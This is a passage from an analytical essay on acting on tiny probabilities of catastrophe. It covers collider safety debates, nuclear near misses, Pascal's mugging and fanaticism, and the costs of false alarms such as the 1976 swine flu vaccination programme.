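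The forum post *datasets that change the odds you exist* uses a rather lower figure, a 25% chance that the Cuban crisis would lead to nuclear war, and guesses that a crisis that severe has a 4% chance of happening in any year. Together these would make the annual risk of nuclear war 1%. At that rate, the chance of no nuclear war in the 62 years after the crisis was about 54%. The post describes two schools of thought on whether those peaceful years should lower the estimate. Thomas's reasoning implies that they should, though not by much. Someone who was evenly split between an annual risk of 1% and one of 0.1% should now give the 1% figure a 36% chance of being right.

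The anthropic shadow is a poor reason to refuse even this small change, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. *nuclear war anthropics*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that a war could devastate the United States and the Soviet Union while people elsewhere survived. Those survivors would know that the war had happened.

If there had been ten crises, each with a 25% chance of nuclear war, the chance of escaping war every time would be under 6%. Across many such worlds, if a war halved the population, only about 11% of the people alive would live in worlds that had escaped, so the selection of survivors would explain very little of our good luck. The LessWrong discussion recommends looking for more likely explanations before accepting that a miracle saved us. One is that 25% is too high. If each crisis had only a 5% chance of leading to war, the chance of escaping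 all ten would be 60%.

Near misses can also help in estimating the risk of extinction, but only by indicating how likely a war is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of nuclear wars would kill everyone. With a 1% annual chance of war, the annual extinction risk would be 1 in 100,000, almost nine times the likely limit for all natural causes together. Over the 74 years to 2100, this comes to about 0.074%, which happens to match the superforecasters' median. But crises that stopped short of war cannot show whether the 0.1% is right. If one nuclear war in ten would kill everyone, the annual risk would be 1 in 1,000, and humanity would still have had a 92% chance of surviving the last 81 years.

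## How small a probability can be and still guide action

In 1999 physicists had to defend a risk far smaller than most of these. Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some people feared that it would destroy the earth. They worried most about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain particles called strange quarks. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract atomic nuclei, absorb them and grow. In the worst case it would consume the planet and leave a ball about 200 metres across.

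Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for an upper limit on the risk that didn't rely on theories about strangelets. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding with each other for billions of years, and some of those collisions resemble the ones at RHIC. If they produced dangerous strangelets, some would end up in newly forming stars and eventually make them explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy every thousand years, so the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet must be below 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would make about 20 billion collisions a year, which put the chance of disaster over its planned ten years below 2 in 100 million, a limit Dar and colleagues called "safe and stringent".

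Another physicist, Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the limit of 2 in 100 million by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public, and he argued that a 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. According to Kent, De Rújula told *New Scientist* that multiplying the risk by the world's population was "absurd". But someone who refuses to multiply needs another way to explain why a risk to everybody is worse than the same risk to one person.

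The laboratory had also asked four physicists to review the danger. They derived limits from the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have been hitting for billions of years. In the first version of their report, they wrote that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase and also refined their calculations. The table uses the revised limits and the latest version of Kent's paper, from 2015, in which he corrected the weakest limit because he had mistakenly doubled it.

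| Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Where it comes from | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 billion | The Moon, least cautious assumptions | 0.12 |
| 2 in 100 million | Exploding stars | 120 |
| 2 in a million | The Moon, more cautious assumptions | 12,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | The Moon, most cautious assumptions | 60,000 |

Kent later guessed why the reviewers had been comfortable with a risk of 1 in 10,000. On their most cautious assumptions in the first version, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the earth, cosmic rays should have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and it would have had practically no chance of surviving. The fact that it has survived therefore looks reassuring. But if RHIC had a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the earth, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon falls to one, and the Moon's chance of surviving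 is 37%. Its survival is therefore strong evidence against a near-certain disaster but hardly any evidence against a 1-in-10,000 risk.

Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the true risk were equal to their upper limit, a run that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the earth.

Kent compared this with British rules for storing nuclear waste, under which regulators wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of an accident until it was below 1 in a million per year. A typical accident would kill about five people. If killing six billion people is at least proportionally worse, the equivalent limit for destroying the world is about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. The limit from exploding stars was two million times higher than this. Counting 10¹⁷ future lives as well lowered Kent's figure to 1 in 10²² per year.

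These rules are extremely strict, though. At the $1 million per life used earlier, five deaths per million years is a loss of $5 a year. Few other activities could meet that standard, and a government that compared costs with benefits would accept a much higher risk. Kent accepted that the benefits of research might justify some risk, but he pointed out that a risk worth taking is not necessarily negligible.

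Some people at the laboratories suggested an "asteroid test", under which a new risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, roughly 1 in a billion per year. Kent didn't see why one danger should excuse another. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend itself by saying that many more people die of old age.

### Limits and estimates

The figure of 120 deaths comes from an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. If a parcel doesn't move the needle on a bathroom scale, it probably weighs less than half a kilogram, but it could weigh far less. Likewise, the number of exploding stars limits how high the risk could be without indicating how high it is. Kent stressed that everything in these calculations was consistent with a risk of zero. He argued that a limit is reassuring by itself only if people would go ahead even if the true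 risk were that high.

The reviewers had other reasons for thinking that RHIC was safe. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four conditions for a disaster:

- Large amounts of strange matter are stable. Physicists have searched hard for stable strange matter and found none.
- Very small lumps last long enough to do damage. Theory suggests that they fall apart.
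- The lumps have a negative charge. A positive charge is overwhelmingly likely, and a positive strangelet would be harmless.
- Collisions at RHIC can produce them. Such collisions are a poor way to make strangelets, and slower collisions, which other machines had already run, should be a better one.

Jaffe and colleagues concluded that established physics ruled out a disaster, and that the limits from the Moon and the stars were not central to the case. In a second paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent described ways those limits could fail. For example, strangelets that decayed fairly quickly might never reach a star but still last long enough to do damage on Earth. He agreed that such flaws did not affect the theoretical case.

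So the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Kent showed that the limits did not prove RHIC safe enough, but the reviewers' case had never depended on such a proof. The threshold formula uses a person's average estimate of the risk, which can be far below the highest figure that observation allows, depending on how much she trusts the physics.

### Compton's three in a million

The best-known figure for an acceptable risk of destroying the world comes from Arthur Compton, a physicist who oversaw part of the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 his colleague Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might set off nuclear reactions in the air. The novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton's account in *American Weekly* in 1959. As Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the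 earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that "calculation proved the figures slightly less."

If Compton did use that limit, he accepted about 7,000 expected deaths, since about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. The Second World War killed more people than that on an average day, so someone who counted only people alive at the time and thought the bomb would shorten the war could have defended the choice.

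Probably no one calculated such a figure. The physicists' report on the question, written up in 1946, contains no probability of disaster and nothing from which Compton could have derived one. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. In a 1991 interview, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), he said that Compton had never seen the calculations. In the 1970s he had written that Buck completely misunderstood Compton and that igniting the air was simply impossible. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because he never corrected an article that made him look reckless. Horgan reports the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than in Buck's article.

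Bethe said he was completely certain at the time of the first test. Yet the 1946 report mentioned a "distant probability" that a reaction might spread in a more complicated way than its calculations allowed for, and it recommended further work. Its conclusion was correct, but the people who had to decide in 1945 could be no surer of it than of the argument behind it.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

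Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a general point about very small probabilities. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The reader also has to consider that it may not be. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

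where P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound. Suppose the report looks excellent and has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that a catastrophe would still be very unlikely if it were flawed, again 1 in 1,000. The total is

(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000)

which is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the figure in the report, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The correction matters only when the stated probability is tiny. A report that estimated a 10% risk would need practically no adjustment.

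A 1-in-1,000 chance of error is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In hospitals, 1–2% of drug doses are wrong, although the arithmetic is easy and lives depend on it.

The background theory can also be wrong. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from inside. Scientists may apply a correct theory badly, as the designers of the Bikini bomb did when they left out a reaction involving lithium. Or somebody may make a simple mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

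The argument from exploding stars has about 30 steps. If each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, there is about a 0.3% chance of at least one. Ord and colleagues believed that the safety case for RHIC did contain a mistake, because it ignored the anthropic shadow until Tegmark and Bostrom corrected it in 2005. If Thomas is right that the shadow needs no correction, then Tegmark and Bostrom made the mistake. Either way, able researchers published an error about whether the collider could destroy the world.

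Some physicists have stated far smaller probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study, reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who helped assess the safety of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. That may accurately describe what the physics implies, but a listener shouldn't assign so low a probability, because nobody is reliable enough to be wrong only once in 10⁴⁰ arguments.

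Several separate arguments can together lower the estimated probability of a disaster. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any tiny black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate at once. Any that didn't evaporate should keep an electric charge, and similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the earth and harmed it. If some were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the earth quickly would also have destroyed dense dead stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. The arguments share some physics, so they aren't fully independent, but together they are much stronger than any one alone.

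The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is the value that matters most in the formula and the hardest to know. Most flaws are harmless. For example, a student's arithmetic mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe does not weaken the bridge. With 6.5 billion people alive and a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument for a collider's safety is flawed, the expected deaths from that possibility are 6,500 if the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1 in 1,000. If that chance is one in a billion, they are less than a hundredth of one death. Ord and colleagues thought it overconfident to choose a very low value without a good reason, but a sceptic can reply that choosing 1 in 1,000 also needs a reason.

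They also answered the objection that by this reasoning nobody could safely drop a pencil, since no argument that pencils are harmless is perfect. Nobody knows of any way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They admitted that their own argument might be wrong too. But if there is a 90% chance that readers should simply accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that they should raise it to one in a million, the average is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

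### Pascal's mugger

The reply about pencils works because nothing favours one side, but somebody may claim to know of a danger or a reward, however absurd. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway. He claims to have magical powers and says he will repay Pascal with any finite number of happy days. Pascal values 2,000 such days twice as much as 1,000 and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be.

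If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth, the mugger can offer a quintillion happy days. The expected gain is then 1,000 happy days, which is worth more than a wallet. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger raises the offer. Unlike Pascal's own argument for believing in God, the trick works with a finite reward.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) describes a mugger who gets the same result from research on existential risk. If 10⁵² future lives are at stake, and the contents of Pascal's wallet would give the mugger a 1-in-10⁴⁰ chance of saving them, handing over the wallet would save a trillion lives on average. This version is the most worrying for anyone who uses Bostrom's largest figures, because the enormous number comes from the existential risk literature and the mugger has to invent only the probability.

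The mugger exploits fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a gain is better than a sure, modest gain if the possible gain is large enough. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of rejecting fanaticism has an unattractive consequence.

Suppose a woman is certain to live for one more year. Someone offers to exchange this for a 99.9% chance of ten more years, with immediate death otherwise. She may then exchange that for a slightly smaller chance of 100 years, and so on. Each exchange makes the possible life ten times as long and reduces her chance by a thousandth of its current value. Each one looks like a good deal. After 20,000 exchanges, she has traded a guaranteed year for a 1-in-490-million chance of an unimaginably long life, and will almost certainly die today.

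Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that she should make every exchange, and so prefer the last gamble to the certain year. If it implies that she should stop somewhere, it is timid, because at that point she turns down a life ten times as long to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each gamble is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first. She could then pay a little for each exchange and end up where she began.

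Most people are probably timid about such large numbers and hardly notice the drawback. They should notice it more when the stakes are familiar. In *Summary*, a short account of the paradox, Francis gives the example of someone who runs out of toilet paper because they won't risk being hit by a car on the way to the shops.

### The defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers conclude that fanaticism is the least bad choice. In Harris's *Summary* of their case, a donor has £1,500 to give. One charity would spend it on mosquito nets and probably save a life. Another hopes to create simulated brains that could live almost forever, but admits this is probably physically impossible. If the value of success is large enough, a fanatic must fund the simulations.

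Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts that conclusion on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. One alternative is to hold that the total value of everything that ever happens has an upper limit. If the ancient Egyptians had very good lives, the world is already closer to that limit, and further lives add less. A donor's choice between the charities could then depend on how happy the Egyptians were, although neither charity can help them.

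Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism will sometimes refuse a gamble even though they know they would accept it whatever they learned about the facts. This is like refusing an umbrella when you know that any weather forecast would make you take it.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, similarly finds that the intuitions against fanaticism can't all be satisfied in full generality. But Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded by Wilkinson's argument or a related one by Beckstead and Thomas, because the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism itself. Weaker versions of these principles can still support fanaticism, so Russell leaves the matter unsettled and thinks every consistent view is strange.

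This literature shows that multiplying probabilities by values gives no natural point below which a probability is too small to count, and that any cutoff someone adds will have drawbacks. It does not follow that governments should give money to muggers, or that they may ignore small risks.

### Where to stop

One proposal is to treat every probability below some cut-off as zero. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested a cut-off of about 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The highest and lowest of these differ by a factor of twenty billion, which suggests that nobody has found a principled way to choose a cut-off.

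Whether a risk falls below a cut-off also depends on how people divide it up. A danger with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone this year has about a 1-in-3.65-million chance of doing so today. Under Borel's cut-off, a government would have to act on the annual risk but could ignore the same risk if it were calculated day by day.

The same problem arises when many people share the cost of a precaution. Take the earlier $100 billion precaution, which lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 80,000. If 100 million people each pay $1,000, each payment lowers it by only 1 in 8 trillion. Under either Borel's cut-off or Condorcet's, each person could ignore a chance that small, but together they would be turning down a precaution whose total effect is above both cut-offs. People who defend cut-offs can answer that the rule should apply to what a group does together. That seems right for governments,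 but it is harder to apply to a donor who doesn't know whether anyone else will pay.

According to *Summary*, an account of the philosopher Petra Kosonen's work, she argues that ignoring tiny probabilities would protect people from Pascal's mugger but would not defeat the case for protecting the far future.

Another proposal is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. If Pascal's limit is 20 billion happy days and he gives the mugger a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, no promise can be worth more to him than about two seconds of happiness. The drawback is that any benefit or harm beyond the limit doesn't count. With a limit of ten billion deaths, a disaster that killed 20 billion people would be no worse than one that killed ten billion. A high enough limit avoids this problem for any population likely to exist soon. If the limit is 10¹⁶ lives, the threshold for the $100 billion precaution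 can't fall below 1 in 10 billion. That would rule out most muggers' promises but none of the hazards whose probability forecasters have seriously estimated.

Pascal could also lower the probability he assigns to a promise in proportion to its size. If he finds an offer of 2,000 days at most half as credible as one of 1,000, the mugger gains nothing by raising it. This is sensible for promises by strangers, since a liar can name a large number as easily as a small one. The rule is less convincing when applied to facts about the universe. Astronomers have good evidence that there are a great many stars, which makes a very large future population possible. That possibility is not evidence that they have miscounted, but it may be a reason to doubt that any one person's action could decide what happens to all of those future people.

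### Are extinction estimates tiny?

Many people who worry about extinction reply that they are not relying on tiny probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), whose title is a slogan for the asymmetry argument, makes this reply about AI. It treats Pascal's mugging as irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The paper compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

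The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is 1 in 260, about 190,000 times the limit that Dar and colleagues set for RHIC. Their median for engineered diseases is lower, at 1 in 10,000, but still a hundred times Borel's cut-off.

The chance that a precaution prevents a disaster is smaller than the chance of the disaster itself, but it need not be tiny. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending on AI safety would have at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. They compare this with cycling 35 miles, which carries about a 1-in-a-million risk of death, yet wearing a helmet is not considered fanatical. If the catastrophe is extinction, their figure implies 80,000 lives saved on average, at $12,500 each, counting only people alive today.

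So the objection about muggers fails against forecasts of this size, if the forecasts are reasonable. A mugger could also claim a 1% chance that he was telling the truth, but his number would deserve no attention because nothing supports it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* accepts that probabilities for AI are rough and rest on expert judgement, but argues that people who can't avoid a decision have to use what they have. Whether expert judgement is good enough evidence is a separate question from whether the probability is tiny.

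### Thorstad on "at least a small probability"

Thorstad thinks that many defenders of existential risk research skip this step. They concede that some claim about the future is unlikely, say it must have at least a small probability, and argue that a small probability is enough when the stakes are very high. He calls this the nontrivial probability gambit. One of his examples is the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who wrote that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, however low they are in the other 99% of cases.

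Thorstad's first objection is that the same argument could be made for any invented catastrophe. He imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. This would be terrible, but no one should give it a 1% probability, and Thorstad is willing to assign it less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Most detailed stories about the distant future must be very unlikely because they exclude one another. At most a hundred incompatible stories can each have a 1% chance of being true.

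He adds that the version of the time of perils hypothesis that gives prevention astronomical value requires risk to be very high now, to fall by a factor of at least 10,000 within a few centuries, and then to stay low for a million years or more. He sees no reason to give that combination a starting probability of 1%.

The gambit also gets weaker each time people repeat it. Suppose a project looks a million times as good as the best alternative, but its advantage depends on three independent claims. If each gets a 1% probability for the sake of argument, their combined probability is one in a million, and the advantage disappears. Defenders may need the same gambit for their moral theory and for fanaticism itself, and Thorstad thinks the combined probability could easily fall below even Monton's cut-off.

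Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him, and that he had chosen 1% as an illustration to correct what he saw as a mistake in Thorstad's earlier work. Thorstad had called the time of perils "probably false" and concluded that this might undermine the case for preventing extinction. Chappell argued that "probably false" isn't enough, because the claim has to be so unlikely that it hardly affects the average. He also rejected the idea that only his side has to produce evidence, since someone who is nearly certain that humanity will never become safe is also making a strong claim about the future.

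Other readers argued on both sides. One said that the time of carols is a bad comparison because it is far more specific than the time of perils and hardly anyone wants it, whereas people want to avoid disasters and may keep working towards that for as long as they exist. A critic of Chappell objected that one very good possibility can't determine an average, because others may be very bad. Another doubted that a precaution taken now would meaningfully change the probability of a huge future, even if such a future is quite likely.

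Chappell is right that an unlikely possibility can account for most of an average, as the 10% chance of lasting safety did earlier. But if that chance were one in a million, it would add almost nothing to the value of the precaution. The argument therefore depends on how likely lasting safety is, and Thorstad is right that the size of the stakes doesn't help us estimate that. His objection is weaker against precautions justified by their benefits to people now alive, because those don't need the risk to stay low for a million years, though they still need evidence about the hazard.

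The strangelet case shows how much difference such evidence can make. Someone who knew no physics might have cautiously given each of the four conditions for a disaster a 1% chance. If the conditions were independent, the chance of all four would have been 1 in 100 million, or 60 expected deaths. Jaffe and colleagues had specific reasons to go much lower. They knew of no plausible reason why strangelets should be negatively charged, and suggestions for how RHIC could make them were even less plausible.

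## What it costs to heed false alarms

The asymmetry argument assumes that people can afford to heed false alarms. The argument applies to every warning above the threshold, so the costs add up even if any single precaution seems affordable. In the earlier example, 8,000 precautions at $100 billion each came to $800 trillion, or nearly seven years of the world's income.

In that example each precaution just broke even, because the calculation treated its hazard as the only one. With 8,000 hazards this is misleading, since saving people from one does them no good if another kills them. If each has a 1-in-8,000 chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one does is

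1 − (1 − 1/8,000)⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63.2%

Each precaution reduces the risk from its hazard by a tenth. Taking all 8,000 lowers the total risk from 63.2% to 59.3%. If everyone's lives are together valued at $8 quadrillion, that reduction is worth about $310 trillion. A government that buys every precaution therefore gets back less than 40 cents per dollar, even though each one looks worth the money on its own.

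Governments also have limited budgets. If they agreed to spend 1% of the world's income on guarding against extinction, they would have about $1.2 trillion a year, enough for 12 of these precautions. If 50 warnings passed the threshold, they would have to choose the best 12. And a government known to spend $100 billion in response to any warning with a 1-in-8,000 chance of being true would probably receive many more such warnings.

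This is a good argument against heeding every warning above a fixed threshold, but it is much weaker against heeding a short list. Researchers seriously discuss closer to ten hazards than 8,000, and ten precautions would cost $1 trillion, less than 1% of annual world income. The overlap between ten such unlikely hazards would make practically no difference. But the argument still needs a realistic price for each false alarm, and real false alarms have cost more than their budgets.

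### The swine flu programme of 1976

The American campaign against swine flu is one of the four genuine false positives that Hansen and Tickner found, and a rare case of a government explicitly using a version of the asymmetry argument. In March 1976, a few weeks after the outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix, the Center for Disease Control (CDC) sent the health secretary a memo recommending vaccination for the whole country, on the grounds that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) recounts what happened next. Sencer was the CDC's director at the time and lost his job soon after the programme stopped, so he had a personal interest in defending it.

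The memo's reasoning was sensible. The programme had a budget of $137 million. According to Hansen and Tickner, the flu pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of a similar loss, the programme was worth its budget as long as the probability of such a pandemic was above about 7%. For a pandemic like the one in 1957, which cost $7 billion, the threshold was about 4%.

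Vaccination began on October 1 and reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks. By then the CDC had found cases among vaccinated people of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and causes weakness or paralysis. Nobody had found swine flu spreading. Officials suspended the programme on December 16.

The syndrome also occurs without vaccination, so the number of cases among vaccinated people overstates the harm. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) counted 1,098 cases nationwide between October and January, 532 of them in recently vaccinated people. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated adults, it estimated that the vaccine caused just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 cases. Relias Media's *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* puts the number of deaths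 at 25, while History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons* puts it at more than 30.

More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. The vaccine's manufacturers had refused to release it until the government agreed to cover such claims, so taxpayers paid $83 million in compensation. Hansen and Tickner think the lawsuits, including legal and administrative costs, probably cost as much as the $100 million the health department spent on the programme. A government that used only the planned budget as C in the threshold formula would have set its threshold too low.

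Even so, the deaths alone don't show that the decision was wrong. Suppose vaccination would have prevented only 3,300 deaths, a tenth of the toll in a pandemic like the one in 1968. Thirty deaths from the vaccine would then have been worth risking if the chance of such a pandemic was above about 1%. Sencer and Millar still believed that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake.

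The better criticism is that the government committed itself, in a single announcement, to developing the vaccine, producing it, testing it and giving it to everybody. It could have made the vaccine first and decided later whether to use it. Harvey Fineberg, who studied the programme for the next health secretary, makes this criticism in *Swine flu of 1976* (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2009). He also faults the CDC for having no plan to reconsider as months passed without another case. A false alarm is recoverable only if people notice the mistake and change course, and the CDC had made that difficult.

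One of the CDC's advisers had suggested stockpiling the vaccine. Others thought that distributing it after a pandemic began would take too long, and the programme's record supports them. At its rate of 4.5 million people a week, vaccinating 200 million would have taken 44 weeks. Because the alarm was false, waiting would have saved money and lives, but it would have given much less protection against a real pandemic.

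### The cost in trust

The damage to public trust is harder to measure. The health secretary commissioned a study from Neustadt and Fineberg, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They judged that the effect on the general public was small and might even be positive, since millions of people had heard of flu shots for the first time, but admitted that nobody had good information on this. Officials, doctors and journalists, however, already saw the programme as a byword for failure. Neustadt and Fineberg listed disregard for the long-term credibility of institutions among its main faults.

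Later accounts are more pessimistic. UPI (2009) reported that historians saw a lasting public backlash against mass vaccination. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine ‘Fiasco’* also reports that the episode affected how Americans saw vaccines, but traces the modern anti-vaccine movement mainly to a retracted paper on autism. Neither article gives a measurement that would overturn Neustadt and Fineberg's judgement.

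The 2009 flu pandemic provides somewhat better evidence. It was real, but much milder than health officials had feared, and many countries were left with large stocks of unused vaccine. *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions*, a Swiss study, describes a crisis of trust in the institutions that had managed the outbreak. *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* reports that seasonal flu vaccination rose during the pandemic in five of eight high-risk groups, then fell in most of the groups the following winter. It suggests that controversy over the mass vaccination campaign may partly explain the fall. If so, the overreaction to the pandemic left people in those groups less protected against seasonal flu.

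### Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

Tornadoes are a good test of whether false alarms breed complacency, because there are so many warnings. About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto 2019). In a 2009 paper, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes that struck the country between 1986 and 2004, allowing for differences such as the strength of the storm and how much notice people had. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%.

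These are large effects, and deaths are a better measure than what people say they would do in a storm. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may be dangerous for some other reason they did not measure.

An experiment can rule out that kind of explanation. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), 354 participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if they froze. Participants whose advice produced more false alarms trusted it less and followed it less often. The effect was statistically significant but moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.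 Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no clear difference, which may be why some later reviews cite the experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect.

Participants did better when the forecast included the probability of freezing. In another experiment with the same task, some people received forecasts with larger errors. On nights when salting was the right choice, people who saw a probability salted 72% of the time, while those who saw only a temperature, with or without advice, salted 58% of the time. A forecast of a 30% chance isn't wrong when the roads stay clear, so people have less reason to start ignoring the forecasts.

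Surveys have given conflicting results. A 2015 study by Trainor and colleagues of 804 people in counties with recent tornado warnings found that a county's actual false alarm rate predicted whether people took shelter, but not how common they thought false alarms were. Lim and colleagues found no such effect on behaviour in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. People there overestimated how accurate the warnings were. Those who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves, perhaps because cautious people pay more attention to warnings of every kind.

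Lim and colleagues' result is reassuring, but their surveys were poorly suited to finding an effect. On average, about 88% of the warnings in participants' counties had been false, and around 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. So few participants lived in places with accurate warnings that the surveys had little to compare. The surveys also relied on people's own accounts of what they had done.

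Frequent false alarms probably make some people less responsive, though probably not by much. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) likewise concludes that a high rate of false alarms weakens people's response over time, and recommends openness about errors to keep their trust. But giving fewer warnings has drawbacks too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes this trade-off: since 2012 American forecasters have had fewer false alarms, but they have also missed more tornadoes and given less notice. Missed tornadoes also reduce trust in forecasters, according to one study that Lim and colleagues review.

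The cost C of heeding an extinction warning should include lost trust. Suppose that heeding a false alarm makes people 10% less likely to heed the next true one, that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a true one, and that the precaution against it would be worth $800 trillion. The lost trust then costs $80 billion on average. Adding this to the $100 billion price of the precaution raises the threshold from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 4,400. The 10% is only a guess, and it may be too high, because extinction warnings come from many different people, and a mistake by astronomers need not make anyone doubt a virologist.

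### Does talk of doom make people give up?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that talk of doom may make people fatalistic, because they have no reason to give up fossil fuels or press governments to change their nuclear policies if humanity is finished anyway. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that such a bleak outlook meant putting themselves and their loved ones first. He also cited the journalist Gregg Easterbrook, who thinks fear of collapse is a major reason Americans have not become happier as they have grown richer.

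This evidence is weak. Pessimism and looking after one's own often went together in the survey, but that doesn't show that warnings caused either. Almost 80% of respondents also agreed that people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future, which suggests they had not given up. One critic of Pinker's book objected that Easterbrook offers no data for his claim. The critic added that fear for the future can also motivate people, and had been their own main reason for working on these risks. That is one person's experience, but Pinker has no better evidence for his view.

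Fatalism also makes less sense as a response to some warnings than to others. Someone who believes that disaster is certain may reasonably stop trying to prevent it, but a 1% chance of disaster that a precaution would halve is no reason to give up. The public may hear both warnings as "we are doomed", so people who give warnings should state the probability and say what would reduce it.

Fear is also unpleasant in itself. Pinker quotes an environmental communicator who says that a quarter of Australian children believe the world will end before they grow up. Even if that belief doesn't change what they do, it is a harm caused by the warnings they have heard, and cost-benefit calculations usually leave it out.

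### When the precaution causes the disaster

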